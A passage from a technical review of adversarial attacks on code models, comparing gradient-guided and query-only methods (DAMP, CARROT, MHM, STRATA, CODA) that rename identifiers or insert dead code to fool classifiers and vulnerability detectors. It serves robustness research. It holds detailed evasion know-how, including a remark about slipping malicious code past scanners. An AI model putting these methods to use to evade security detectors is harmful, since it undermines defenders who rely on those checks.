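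Location should matter less as the budget approaches the number of sites. In the two-line function above, an attacker with $k = 5$ can edit every site, so choosing sites makes no difference. If many of the Java methods were that short, it would explain the gain of 0.25 points, but Srikant and colleagues don't report how many sites the programs have. On Python, the gain from choosing sites grew between $k = 1$ and $k = 5$. The success rate of the smoothed attack rose only from about 50% at $k = 5$ to 60% at $k = 20$.

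Print statements are the least defensible of the six remaining edits. Srikant and colleagues write that omitting them does not affect the success rate. This is nearly true for the smoothed alternating attack at $k = 5$, where the rate fell from 51.68% to 51.24%, but at $k = 1$ it fell from 30.25% to 26.46%. Even without print statements, choosing the sites raised the success rate by 3.83 percentage points at $k = 1$ and 7.56 at $k = 5$.

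### Later uses of the formulation

*TextGrad* applies the same site and token variables to text classifiers. Each word can change independently, but the altered text should still read naturally, so Hou and colleagues take candidate words from a language model and penalize replacements that make the text less fluent.

They also replace the negative cross-entropy with

$$\ell_{\text{attack}} = \max\left(Z_{\text{original}} - \max_{c \neq \text{original}} Z_c,\; 0\right)$$

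where $Z_c$ is the network's score for class $c$ before it converts the scores into probabilities. This loss is zero once another class has caught up with the original one. From then on, the optimizer stops trying to make the wrong answer more confident and only improves the fluency. For code, the same loss could leave room for a penalty on strange names.

Hou and colleagues compared *TextGrad* with a greedy search that ranks the same candidate words by their effect on the prediction. The table gives success rates against BERT on a sentiment task.

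| Share of words the attack may change | HotFlip | Greedy search | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.26% | 18.04% | 31.56% |
| 15% | 39.80% | 68.46% | 77.73% |
| 30% | 59.96% | 90.07% | 95.81% |

*TextGrad* beats greedy search by 13.5 points with the smallest budget and 5.7 with the largest, as one would expect if careful placement matters most when few edits are allowed. But *TextGrad* also chooses the words differently and restarts its search several times, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of placement.

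In *CLAWSAT* (Jia, Srikant and colleagues, 2022), Srikant and four of the original co-authors pick the sites at random and optimize only the tokens. The paper generates adversarial programs while training a network to give equivalent programs similar internal representations. The attack chooses the tokens that move the edited program's representation furthest from the original's, so it doesn't need correct answers. They probably chose random sites to save computation, since the attack has to run on every batch of training data.

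Other recent attacks find sites without this optimization. *AACEGEN Attention Guided Adversarial Code Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (2024) uses the model's attention, the weights with which it combines information from different tokens, to find the code elements that matter most to a prediction. *Iterative Generation of Adversarial Example for Deep Code Models* (2025) criticizes query-only attacks, which typically rank a program's identifiers by an importance score or by their context and then replace them one after another, for making too little use of failed attempts and getting stuck in local optima. An attack can get stuck this way in the example with sites A and B, where a ranking based on the current tokens puts B first and the attacker may never try a better token at A.

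## Gradients as a guide for mutation search

In gradient-guided mutation, an attacker edits a real program in small steps and uses the gradient only to decide which edits to try. Srikant and colleagues instead optimize blends of programs and have to recover a real program at the end. In software testing, a mutation usually changes what a program does, but the attacker's edits have to preserve its behaviour.

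Each round of the search has four steps:

1. Propose edits that keep the program valid and its behaviour unchanged.
2. Rank or filter them by gradient.
3. Run the model on the ones that remain.
4. Stop if a prediction is wrong. Otherwise, keep the best program and start again.

An attacker can use the gradient to choose where to change the program, for example by picking the variable where a change has the largest estimated effect. The gradient can also be used to choose the replacement, as when Yefet and colleagues rank 100,000 names for one variable. A third use is to screen random proposals. An attacker might draw 200 random renamings, score them all with one backward pass, and run the model on the best ten.

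Screening only pays off if the gradient keeps more than its share of the edits that work. Suppose a fraction $p$ of all proposals would succeed, and the attacker keeps a fraction $k$ of the proposals, which includes a fraction $r$ of the successful ones. The success rate among the remaining proposals is then

$$p \cdot \frac{r}{k}$$

If 1% of names work, an unguided attacker needs about 100 runs of the model. If the tenth of names that score best under the gradient contains half of the working names, the success rate rises to 5% and the attacker needs about 20 runs. But if that tenth contains only a twentieth of the working names, the attacker needs about 200 runs, twice as many as without the gradient.

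### Random renaming without a gradient

*Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents an attack that searches without gradients, the Metropolis-Hastings Modifier (MHM). MHM picks one of the program's own identifiers at random, renames it to a random name from the vocabulary, runs the model on the result, and then accepts or rejects the new name.

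The decision rule comes from Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a method for drawing samples from a distribution by making random moves and rejecting some of them. MHM samples from a distribution over valid programs, $\pi(x) \propto 1 - p_\theta(y \mid x)$, which favours programs that the model gets wrong. The general rule accepts a move from $x$ to $x'$ with probability

$$\alpha = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\pi(x')\, Q(x \mid x')}{\pi(x)\, Q(x' \mid x)}\right)$$

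where $Q(x' \mid x)$ is the probability of proposing $x'$ from $x$. MHM proposes all names with equal probability, so the two $Q$ terms approximately cancel:

$$\alpha \approx \min\left(1,\; \frac{1 - p_\theta(y \mid x')}{1 - p_\theta(y \mid x)}\right)$$

Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95. MHM always accepts a renaming that lowers this to 0.90, because the ratio is 0.10/0.05 = 2. It accepts one that raises the probability to 0.98 in 40% of cases (0.02/0.05). Accepting some renamings that raise the probability lets the search continue when it can't find one that lowers it. The printed pseudocode calculates the ratio's denominator from the original program in every round, but the derivation requires the current program.

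Zhang and colleagues tested MHM on OJ, a collection of C and C++ solutions to 104 programming problems, where the model has to identify which problem a program solves. They attacked 1,000 correctly classified programs for each of two models. MHM succeeded on 71.3% of them against an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the tokens in order, and on 92.1% against ASTNN, which reads syntax trees. ASTNN was less robust even though it was more accurate before the attack (98.2% versus 92.9%). One successful attack renamed `sushu`, the romanized Chinese for "prime number", to `maxindex`.

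The same experiment shows why the proposals should be valid from the start. GeneticAttack, a method designed for ordinary text, misled the LSTM on 92.5% of the programs, but only 11.1% of the misleading programs were valid, so its success rate was 10.3%.

Zhang and colleagues write that gradients are difficult to use on source code because it is discrete, although DAMP had already used them on code in 2019. They also cite a white-box attack on ordinary text by Zhang, Zhou, Miao and Li (2019) that uses gradients to make the proposals. With such proposals, the $Q$ terms no longer cancel. If the gradient makes a renaming ten times as likely to be proposed as its reverse, the correct rule divides the acceptance ratio by ten before capping it at 1. An attacker who needs only one wrong prediction, not a faithful sample, can omit this correction.

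### How CARROT chooses names

CARROT, the framework in *Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* (2022), uses gradients to guide part of its mutation search. Its I-CARROT attack uses the gradient to rename identifiers, while S-CARROT inserts and deletes dead statements without it. CARROT was one of the baselines for GraphCodeAttack.

Both attacks use hill climbing. In each round, I-CARROT creates $n$ versions of the program, each with a different new name for an identifier, and runs the model on all of them. If none produces a wrong answer, I-CARROT moves to the version with the lowest probability for the correct answer, but only if that probability is lower than the current program's.

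For an old name $s$ and a new name $t$, the score is

$$S(t) = \frac{E_t - E_s}{\|E_t - E_s\|} \cdot g$$

This is DAMP's first-order estimate divided by the distance between the two embeddings. I-CARROT therefore ranks names by how closely the shift in embedding aligns with the gradient, regardless of its size. Dividing by the distance removes the advantage of names with long embeddings, but it can favour a name that barely changes the embedding. If the gradient is $g = (1, 0)$, a name that shifts the embedding by $(0.1, 0)$ scores 1, although its estimated rise in loss is only 0.1. A name that shifts it by $(3, 1)$ scores 0.95, with an estimated rise of 3. DAMP would score the second name much higher.

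The formula takes the old name as given, so the gradient chooses the replacement but not the place.

I-CARROT computes one gradient per round and then runs the model $n$ times. *Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* treats the time to compute the gradient as negligible. That is reasonable for the GRU and LSTM (both recurrent networks) and ASTNN, where $n$ was 40. For the other models, including CodeBERT, $n$ was only 5. A backward pass typically takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so the gradient would add 40% or more to the time per round for these models.

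To keep the program valid, I-CARROT renames only variables, types and functions that the program defines, and changes every occurrence. It leaves out identifiers that unavailable files may depend on. New names must be legal identifiers that the program has not already defined. As written, this rule and the similar one in MHM do not exclude the names of library functions, so a local C variable could be renamed to `printf`, which would break any later call to `printf` in the same scope. Zhang and colleagues report that all of MHM's adversarial programs compiled and gave the same results on the test cases, so the problem apparently did not arise there.

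### Dead statements

S-CARROT inserts statements such as `;`, `if(false);` and `while(false);` at random positions, or deletes statements from a list of removable ones. It can also insert `printf("")`, which prints nothing and so avoids the objection to ordinary print statements. The chance of inserting rather than deleting is

$$1 - \frac{n_{\text{ins}}}{n_{\max}}$$

where $n_{\text{ins}}$ is the number of statements inserted so far and $n_{\max}$ is the limit. With five insertions and a limit of 20, it is 75%. A compiler's dead-code elimination could remove these statements before the model reads the program, but *Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* notes that most models of the time had no such preprocessing.

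The CARROT paper gives two reasons for not using gradients to insert or delete statements: most models provide no gradient for a whole statement, and insertion and deletion are discrete operations with no derivative. Srikant and colleagues had already worked around the second problem by giving each possible insertion a weight between 0 and 1. Still, CARROT's dead statements have no names to fill in, so a gradient could only help choose which one to insert and where.

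The paper also argues that S-CARROT would converge to the same distribution with or without a gradient, because hill climbing is a special case of Metropolis-Hastings sampling. This seems wrong, since hill climbing never accepts a move that makes the attack worse. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.95, edit A alone raises it to 0.97, edit B alone raises it to 0.96, and the two together lower it to 0.40. A hill climber that makes one edit at a time rejects both. MHM's rule would accept A 60% of the time, and would then always accept B.

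### CARROT's results

The experiments used the OJ, OJClone and CodeChef datasets. In OJClone, the task is to detect whether two programs solve the same problem. CodeChef contains contest submissions labelled as correct, wrong, too slow or crashing. The table shows the average relative fall in accuracy on OJ or F1 on the other two. The random attacks try one edit per round and keep it if it lowers the probability of the correct answer. The figures for the random attacks are averages over the model and dataset pairs, calculated from the published results for each model.

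| Models | Random renaming | I-CARROT | Random dead statements | S-CARROT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, LSTM, ASTNN | 57.3% | 93.2% | 34.9% | 78.8% |
| LSCNN, TBCNN, CodeBERT, CDLH | 59.9% | 77.4% | 27.8% | 46.8% |

LSCNN applies convolutions to statements, TBCNN applies them to syntax trees, and CDLH is a tree-based clone detector. CodeBERT, a 12-layer transformer, was not robust either, despite being pre-trained on code. I-CARROT lowered CodeBERT's F1 on CodeChef by more than 90% from its pre-attack score of 76.2.

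I-CARROT's advantage over random renaming can't be credited entirely to the gradient, because I-CARROT also tests more candidates. On the GRU, LSTM and ASTNN, it could test up to 2,000 per program (40 in each of 50 rounds), while random renaming could test only 100. S-CARROT uses no gradient and differs from its random baseline mainly in how many candidates it tests per round. On the same three models, it gains 44 points over that baseline, compared with I-CARROT's gain of 36 points over random renaming.

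MHM is a better comparison because it had the same limits of 40 candidates and 50 rounds on these three models. Across all the models, I-CARROT reduced performance by 87.2% on average, compared with 75.5% for MHM. The next table shows the average resources used in a successful attack on the GRU, LSTM and ASTNN.

| Attack | Model runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| MHM | 457 | 5.8 s |
| I-CARROT | 174 | 2.6 s |
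| S-CARROT | 210 | 2.1 s |

I-CARROT took about 15 milliseconds per model run and MHM about 13, so I-CARROT was faster overall because it needed fewer runs. The difference was largest for ASTNN on OJ, where I-CARROT needed 123 runs, about a tenth as many as MHM.

MHM's published algorithm tests one name per round, so 50 rounds could not add up to 457 runs. The version in this comparison must have tested several names per round, as I-CARROT does. I-CARROT differs from that version in where it gets the names and how it decides whether to accept them. A hill climber that tested 40 random names per round would separate the effects of these two differences, but the experiments did not include one.

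Nine volunteers with programming experience also looked for unusual parts, such as odd names, in short programs from OJ. There were 25 originals and 25 adversarial programs from each renaming attack. The volunteers found an average of 0.84 unusual parts in I-CARROT's programs, 0.97 in MHM's and 1.02 in those from random renaming, and about half as many in the originals as in I-CARROT's. *Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* suggests that I-CARROT does better because it needs fewer edits. The run counts support this, since 174 runs at 40 candidates per round is only about four rounds, and each round adds at most one renaming. But with 25 programs per attack, the differences between the attacks may be due to chance.

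MHM did much better than CARROT against ASTNN and TBCNN on OJClone. Both models read syntax trees, but that alone can't explain the result, because I-CARROT was especially efficient against ASTNN on OJ. The researchers found in their logs that I-CARROT got stuck in local optima, and they suggest that attacks on clone detectors benefit from randomness.

### Attention and masking instead of gradients

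Other attacks guide the search without computing a derivative. AACEGEN, the attention-guided attack, aims to reduce the number of model runs and to produce more natural code. In a transformer, attention combines vectors $v_i$ from different tokens using weights $a_i$ that are positive and add up to 1:

$$o = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

The model computes these weights during an ordinary forward pass, so the attacker needs almost no extra computation to get them. If the weights are held fixed, $a_i$ is also the derivative of the output $o$ with respect to $v_i$, so attention is one factor in the full gradient. But it doesn't account for how the rest of the network uses $o$. Suppose `count` has a weight of 0.6 and `tmp` has 0.1, but the later layers ignore the kind of change caused by renaming `count` and multiply the change caused by renaming `tmp` by five. Renaming `count` then has an effect of 0 and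 renaming `tmp` has an effect of 0.5, although attention ranks `count` first. Attention also gives no ranking of possible new names.

In Yang and colleagues' pseudocode, HogVul's "masking-based gradient analysis" masks tokens, runs the detector on the masked code and computes importance scores from the results. The pseudocode contains no derivative or backward pass, so the analysis does not compute a gradient in the sense used by DAMP or CARROT.

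The usual importance score for masking is a difference between two outputs:

$$I_i = p_\theta(y \mid x) - p_\theta(y \mid x \text{ with token } i \text{ masked})$$

Masking resembles taking a derivative, since both describe how the output responds to a change in the input. It measures the exact effect of substituting the mask, while a gradient estimates the effect of every possible replacement. Neither measures the effect of HogVul's next edit, such as turning a `while` loop into a `for` loop.

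| Guide | What the attacker needs | Cost for 300 tokens | Ranks places | Ranks new names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | model weights | one forward and one backward pass | yes | yes |
| Attention | attention weights from inside the model | one forward pass | yes | no |
| Masking each token | output probabilities | 301 forward passes | yes | no |

HogVul has too few queries to mask every token of a long function separately. It processed 69 functions with a budget of 5,000 queries and 436 with 30,000, or about 70 queries per function, and a single round with its population of 20 candidates would use 20 of these. It must therefore mask only some tokens or mask them in groups, unless the reported count leaves out the masking runs. Yang and colleagues tested HogVul without any structural edits, but not with structural edits at random places, so the contribution of masking is unknown.

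The word "attribution" is ambiguous in the same way. It means estimating how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction, which some methods do with gradients and others by masking. The term alone therefore doesn't show whether an attack is gradient-guided. *Attribution guided Adversarial Code Prompt Generation for Code Completion Models* (2024), for example, uses attribution to guide a search over 14 kinds of code mutation in an attack on code completion models.

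### Why the attack still has to run the model

The first-order estimate can rank the names wrongly, as it did with `sum` and `tmp`. Even a correct ranking doesn't show whether the best edit changes the prediction. Lowering the probability of "vulnerable" from 99% to 60% raises the loss a lot, but the detector still correctly predicts "vulnerable".

Renaming can also change more than the embedding that the gradient describes. On a model that splits names into pieces, replacing a one-piece name with a three-piece name lengthens the input and shifts every later token, but the gradient was computed for the old layout. Running the model on the edited code accounts for these changes and lets the hill climber reject an edit that made the attack less successful.

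### When the gradient misleads the search

The loss is nearly flat when the model is very confident in the correct label. In the toy model with `sum` and `tmp`, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score $s$ was −0.119 at $s = 2$, but it would be only about −0.00005 at $s = 10$. This shrinks every name's estimate by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, the probability of the correct label rounds to exactly 1 when $s$ exceeds about 17, and the gradient can then become zero for every name. Running the model may not help either, because the probability can still round to 1 after a small improvement. An attacker with white-box access can avoid both problems by using $s$ instead of the loss or the probability.

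The gradient can also be zero because of the network's design. TBCNN uses max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value of each feature across the nodes of the syntax tree. If two nodes have values of 3 and 1, the output is 3, and the derivative with respect to the smaller value is zero. A new name that raised the 1 to 5 would change the output, but the gradient does not reflect this. Max-pooling may have contributed to I-CARROT's poor result against TBCNN on OJClone, though nobody has tested this.

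Unlike random proposals, the gradient-guided search can also get stuck on the same names. If none of I-CARROT's 40 candidates for an identifier improves the attack, the program stays the same, so the gradient and the 40 best names will be the same the next time the attack tries that identifier. In a program with six identifiers, six failed rounds could exhaust all the attack's candidates, and the other 44 rounds would repeat them.

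An attacker can keep a list of names already tested and move further down the ranking, or mix in some random names. HogVul has similar safeguards but doesn't use a gradient. It makes random changes with a probability of 10% and switches to the other kind of edit after two rounds without progress.

Some edits, such as unrolling a loop or deleting a dead statement, have no token to differentiate with respect to. A mutation search could choose these edits at random and use the gradient only for names, as Ramakrishnan and colleagues do with their sketches. CARROT has both kinds of edit but runs them as separate attacks, so its experiments do not show how well they would work together.

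## What gradients add over queries alone

Suppose a program has five variables and the attacker has a list of 10,000 names, so there are 50,000 ways to rename one variable. Trying them all with query-only access takes 50,000 queries, but an attacker with white-box access can use gradients to get an approximate score for each from a single forward and backward pass.

A gradient-guided attacker has only a few names to check. On one variable, a DAMP search with a width and depth of 2 needs three backward passes, at most six forward passes to check candidates, and one forward pass on the original program. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, the total is equivalent to at most 13 forward passes, compared with 10,000 for trying every name.

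The comparison makes queries look worse than they are. A model run in CARROT's experiments took about 15 milliseconds, so 50,000 runs would take about 12.5 minutes. At that rate, attacking 20,000 programs would take a researcher 174 days, which is too slow, but 12.5 minutes is probably acceptable to someone who wants to get one malicious function past a scanner. Trying every option becomes impractical once the attacker can combine edits. Renaming two of the five variables allows 10 pairs of variables and 100 million pairs of names for each, for a total of a billion programs.

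An attacker also needs only a name that works, not the best one, so the value of a gradient depends on how much more often its top-ranked names succeed than names the attacker could pick with less effort.

### Equal numbers of tries

Yefet and colleagues compared DAMP with several cheaper ways of choosing a name for code2vec, and gave each the same number of tries. One picks names at random from the vocabulary. Another, which they call TFIDF, uses a table of how often each variable name $v$ occurs in training methods called $y$:

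$$\text{score}(v, y) = \frac{\#(y, v)}{\#(v)}$$

A variable name that occurs 50 times, 40 of them in methods called "sort", scores 0.8 for "sort". Building a table of these scores requires the training data but not the model. Another approach tested for targeted attacks was to name the variable after the target. An attack aiming for "load" renames a variable to `load` and then tries the names with the nearest embeddings.

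The next table gives success rates for all the attacks, with the targeted figures averaged over the ten target names.

| Choice of name | Untargeted, renaming | Untargeted, unused declaration | Targeted, renaming | Targeted, unused declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 65.90% | 45.10% | not tested | not tested |
| Frequency table | 46.47% | 16.00% | 28.2% | 12.4% |
| The target's own name | not tested | not tested | 10.6% | 0.7% |
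| DAMP | 94.00% | 78.17% | 38.5% | 17.2% |

This is the cleanest comparison available because the model, the programs, the kind of edit and the number of names tested are all the same. The gradient clearly helps, but even without it, an untargeted attack that tries a handful of random names fools code2vec on two thirds of the methods.

A rough calculation gives the number of random names needed to match DAMP. Suppose the random attack tried six names per method and every method was equally fragile. For 34.10% of predictions to remain unchanged after six names, each name must have about a 16% chance of changing the prediction. At that rate, 16 random names would lower the unchanged share to 6%, matching DAMP. But methods probably differ in fragility. If one name in two works on half of the methods and one in 15 works on the rest, six names again leave about 34% unchanged, but reaching 6% takes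 31 names. The number could be much higher if some methods are very hard to attack. Yefet and colleagues did not report results for more random tries, so gradients could save a few dozen queries per method or far more.

In targeted renaming, the frequency table beat DAMP on four of the ten targets (`mergeFrom`, `size`, `value` and `run`). It led by an average of 4.3 points on those four, mostly because of `run`, while DAMP led by an average of 20.1 points on the other six. An attacker with the training data but no access to the model's weights can therefore achieve much of DAMP's targeted success. The table's poor untargeted result is harder to interpret because the formula needs a target label, and Yefet and colleagues don't say which one they used when any wrong prediction counted as a success.

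The graph networks give the strongest evidence for gradients. There the cheap method changes the characters of a variable name at random.

| Model | Random characters, untargeted | DAMP, untargeted | Random characters, targeted | DAMP, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGNN | 3.76% | 42.01% | 2.16% | 31.00% |
| GNN-FiLM | 4.44% | 16.45% | 3.81% | 12.38% |

Gradients help more when few names fool the model. DAMP succeeds 11 times as often as random characters in the untargeted attack on GGNN, but only 1.4 times as often as random names on code2vec.

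### A random baseline that scored zero

Srikant and colleagues also tested random edits and reported a success rate of 0.00% on Python and Java, with either one or five edited sites. They conclude that a random transformation has little effect on a model. Their rate is far below the 65.90% on code2vec, but several differences between the experiments would lower it.

Yefet's random attack had several tries and succeeded if any of them worked, while Srikant and colleagues don't say how many draws they made. If about 16% of names work on code2vec, an attacker with a single try would succeed 16% of the time instead of 66%. Srikant and colleagues also measure success by the share of output tokens that are wrong, so one mistake in a three-part name counts as a third of a success, and 16% could shrink to about 5%. Their target is a seq2seq network that reads subtokens, and it may be less sensitive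 to one strange name than code2vec is. Their attack also picks both the site and the token at random, and some sites have little effect on the output.

All of this could explain a low number, but not exactly zero. The experiments covered about 5,100 programs. If a random edit changed the output of only one program in 1,000, the chance of seeing no changes would be about 0.6%. Ramakrishnan and colleagues, using the same kind of network and overlapping transformations, found that a single randomly filled edit lowered F1 by up to 4.0 points. A sampling procedure that often left the program unedited would produce a zero, but Srikant and colleagues say only that they selected sites and tokens at random. Measuring the value of gradients against this baseline would be unwise.

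### Long embeddings instead of gradients

*STRATA*, presented at a workshop in 2021, goes further and claims that an attack without gradients can beat the gradient-based ones. One of its three authors, Una-May O'Reilly, is also an author of Srikant's paper. The target is code2seq, which splits a variable name into tokens and adds up the embeddings of the first five:

$$e(\text{name}) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} E_{t_i}$$

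The attack relies on a pattern in the lengths (L2 norms) of these embeddings. Tokens that are rare in the training data have short embeddings, and length grows with frequency up to a point, but the most frequent tokens have short embeddings again. The researchers' explanation is that a rare token doesn't occur often enough for the model to learn much from it, while a token that occurs everywhere gives the model little information about any particular method. In a separate check, they found that about 90% of the embeddings hardly moved from their random starting values during training.

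A token with a long embedding should have more influence on the prediction, so the attack works as follows:

1. Pick one local variable at random.
2. Pick a token at random from the $n$ tokens with the longest embeddings or, without access to the weights, from the $n$ most frequent tokens in the training data.
3. Build a new name from the token and rename the variable.

For the model trained on Java-small, $n$ is 1,000 for embedding length and 1,800 for frequency, out of 71,766 tokens. The new name can be a single token, five tokens drawn separately, or one token repeated five times, such as `missionMissionMissionMissionMission`. Because code2seq adds the token embeddings, repeating a token five times makes the sum five times as long as a single embedding. Five different tokens with perpendicular embeddings of equal length would make it only about 2.2 times as long ($\sqrt{5}$).

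#### The claim against gradient attacks

The gradient results in the comparison come from *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, by Ramakrishnan and colleagues. The table shows F1 scores on Java-small.

| Attack | F1 before | F1 after | Share of F1 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, rename a local variable | 41.4 | 38.9 | 93.9% |
| Gradient, wrap in try-catch | 41.4 | 33.6 | 81.2% |
| Gradient, insert a print statement | 41.4 | 31.2 | 75.3% |
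| Gradient, worst of eight transformations | 41.4 | 24.6 | 59.4% |
| Repeated token, 1,800 most frequent | 42.5 | 32.8 | 77.2% |
| Repeated token, 1,000 longest embeddings | 42.5 | 31.6 | 74.4% |

The repeated token does far more damage than the gradient-chosen variable name and about as much as the gradient-chosen print statement. The worst-case attack is much stronger than all three, which *STRATA* attributes to that attack's larger transformation.

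The same objection applies to the comparison with renaming, because the gradient attack fills its hole with one vocabulary entry, while the repeated name contains five. The next table separates the effect of the token from that of the repetition. It covers only methods with a local variable to rename, on which code2seq's F1 was 36.9 before the attack.

| Tokens drawn from | One token | Five separate tokens | One token five times |
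|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vocabulary | 38.1 | 35.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,800 most frequent | 37.2 | 28.4 | 23.1 |
| 1,000 longest embeddings | 36.2 | 26.3 | 21.4 |

With a one-token name, choosing a long embedding lowers F1 from 36.9 to 36.2, or 98.1% of the original score. The gradient attack lowered F1 to 93.9% of the original with one token, even though its average includes methods with nothing to rename. The gradient attack therefore did better on this dataset at equal name length, but the two groups trained their models separately, so the exact gap isn't reliable.

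Repeating a token drawn from the whole vocabulary causes a drop of 5.9 points, compared with 15.5 for a token with a long embedding. The larger drop comes from combining repetition with a long embedding, as the formula suggests, since multiplying a short vector by five still gives a fairly short one. A gradient attack could also fill five holes in a name, but nobody has compared the two attacks with five tokens each.

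Results on the other datasets are mixed. For the model trained on Python, one token with a long embedding lowered F1 from 31.3 to 24.9. For the model trained on the largest Java dataset, it lowered F1 from 60.8 to 54.2, but a token from the whole vocabulary lowered it slightly more, to 53.6. Five copies of a token from the whole vocabulary changed 77.3% of that model's predictions, and restricting the choice to tokens with long embeddings raised this only to 86.3%.

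The researchers chose $n$ by trying a range of values and keeping the one with the lowest F1 on the test set, which somewhat favours their attack. On a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the tokens in both directions, tokens with long embeddings worked no better than random ones, although the embeddings showed the same pattern. The researchers suspect the results differ because code2seq adds token embeddings together.

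The attack does save computation, though. On a machine with 24 processor cores and no graphics card, it took less than five minutes to prepare and then edited 20,000 programs within seconds. The gradient attack took several hours on the same machine.

The targeted version of the attack repeats the desired output token five times. On the Java-small model, it succeeded for 58.7% of targets with long embeddings and 2.1% of targets from the whole vocabulary. A similar attack on code2vec, which names a variable after the target, succeeded 10.6% of the time. But the repeated-token attack only needs the token to appear somewhere in the predicted name, which is easier than forcing the whole name.

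### Two attacks that report beating CARROT

GraphCodeAttack had a success rate of 84.1% in authorship attribution, against 59.8% for CARROT. CARROT is best known for its gradient-guided renaming, but Nguyen and colleagues ran the variant that renames identifiers at random because they wanted an attack that fits query-only access. The result therefore shows that their dead code beat random renaming rather than gradient-guided renaming.

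They justify the choice by saying that random renaming is CARROT's best variant against transformers. But in CARROT's published averages for the group of models that includes CodeBERT, the gradient-guided variant did clearly more damage than random renaming. Those averages also cover three other models, so they don't show which variant works better against CodeBERT itself.

The edits also differ in size and kind. Against CodeBERT on vulnerability detection, GraphCodeAttack's insertions averaged 57% of the program's length, while random renaming changed 14% of the tokens. On the authorship task with the 84.1% result, however, GraphCodeAttack changed less than CARROT did (14% against 26%), so the amount of editing can't explain its better result there. A more likely reason is that new code can introduce conditions and calculations, which renaming can't.

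GraphCodeAttack also starts with more information than CARROT and ALERT, which did not use the task's training programs. To find its fragments, GraphCodeAttack first collects the target model's predictions on those programs, 21,854 of them for vulnerability detection. All the attacks then had the same limit of 2,000 steps.

#### CODA and the runner-up class

*Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (Tian, Chen and Jin, 2023) presents CODA, an attack that takes its edits from other programs. In the paper's example, CodeBERT correctly classifies a C function as sorting an array. The training data also contains a palindrome checker that uses `while` loops and the names `t` and `len`. When CODA changes the sorting function's `for` loops to `while` loops and renames `a` and `n` to `t` and `len`, CodeBERT predicts "palindrome" with a probability of 90.88%.

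The attack has four steps:

1. Find the model's second most likely class for the program, sample 256 training programs that the model correctly assigns to that class, and keep the 64 most similar to the target program.
2. Create 64 versions of the target program by rewriting loops, branches, arithmetic and constants at random, with a preference for the forms that are common in the selected programs. Keep the version most similar to them.
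3. Pair the program's identifiers with identifiers from the selected programs, and sort the pairs by similarity of meaning.
4. Rename one identifier at a time, starting with the most similar pair, and run the model after each renaming until its prediction changes.

If the selected programs contain one loop form 30 times and the alternative 10 times, CODA changes each occurrence of the alternative with 75% probability.

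Averaged over five tasks, CODA's attacks on CodeBERT succeeded for 73.0% of programs, compared with 42.9% for CARROT and 38.5% for ALERT. On GraphCodeBERT, CODA succeeded for 73.6%, CARROT for 38.9% and ALERT for 46.7%. CODA also ran the target model 66% fewer times than CARROT on CodeBERT and 34% fewer times on GraphCodeBERT. The time saving was proportionally smaller (197 hours in total, compared with 291 for CARROT), probably because CODA also uses a separate copy of CodeBERT to measure similarity.

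Tian and colleagues describe CARROT as guided by gradients and say they used its published implementation and recommended settings. However, only one of CARROT's two main attacks uses a gradient, and they don't say which they ran. They also write that DAMP can't attack CodeBERT and similar models because it requires one-hot encoding. This is wrong, since any embedding lookup has an equivalent one-hot form, and Wang and colleagues have run a version of DAMP on a much larger code-search model. Tian and colleagues' experiments therefore include no attack that definitely used a gradient.

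CODA can make more kinds of edits than ALERT, which only renames. Without the structural edits, CODA still succeeded on 62.7% of programs against CodeBERT, 20 points more than CARROT. Choosing the 64 training programs at random did much more harm, lowering the success rate to 30.8%, below CARROT's. Most of CODA's strength therefore comes from selecting training programs that the model confuses with the target. Names from the runner-up class serve a similar purpose to Yefet's frequency table, which also links names to labels through the training data.

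The attacks did not all succeed on the same programs. In 7.5% of cases, CARROT found an adversarial program where CODA and ALERT both failed. In 30.7%, only CODA succeeded.

#### The same attack with two different scores

The GraphCodeAttack and CODA papers share three tasks and two models, and report identical model accuracies before the attack, so their results for the older attacks should match. The table shows the success rates each paper reports.

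| Task and model | ALERT, Nguyen and colleagues | ALERT, Tian and colleagues | CARROT, random renaming, Nguyen and colleagues | CARROT, variant not named, Tian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship, CodeBERT | 33.7% | 35.8% | 48.5% | 44.4% |
| Authorship, GraphCodeBERT | 61.5% | 61.5% | 59.8% | 31.7% |
| Vulnerabilities, CodeBERT | 53.6% | 53.6% | 62.0% | 33.7% |
| Vulnerabilities, GraphCodeBERT | 76.9% | 77.0% | 74.6% | 37.4% |
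| Clones, CodeBERT | 27.3% | 27.8% | 10.8% | 20.8% |
| Clones, GraphCodeBERT | 8.0% | 8.0% | 10.2% | 3.5% |
| Mean | 43.5% | 43.9% | 44.3% | 28.6% |

The results for ALERT are almost identical, while those for CARROT differ by up to a factor of nearly three. If Tian and colleagues ran the gradient-guided variant, it performed much worse than random renaming on vulnerability detection, the opposite of what CARROT's developers found on other tasks. A smaller search budget or a different variant seems more likely. Both groups also had to extend CARROT to languages it didn't support, so their versions may differ in other ways.

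On these six combinations, CODA's mean success rate was 71.2% and GraphCodeAttack's was 58.0%. CODA would still lead even the stronger CARROT results by 27 points. CODA is a strong attack, but how it compares with a gradient attack on the same model is unknown.

### Natural names leave less for a gradient to do

The baselines also differ in which names they allow. ALERT, published in 2022, accepts only names that could plausibly appear in the program. It hides a variable, uses a language model trained on code to generate names for the gap, and keeps those closest to the original name. It then ranks the program's variables by how much hiding each one changes the attacked model's output, and replaces them one at a time, choosing each time the name that most lowers the probability of the correct answer. If this greedy search fails, ALERT switches to a genetic algorithm, which combines and randomly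 changes whole sets of renamings.

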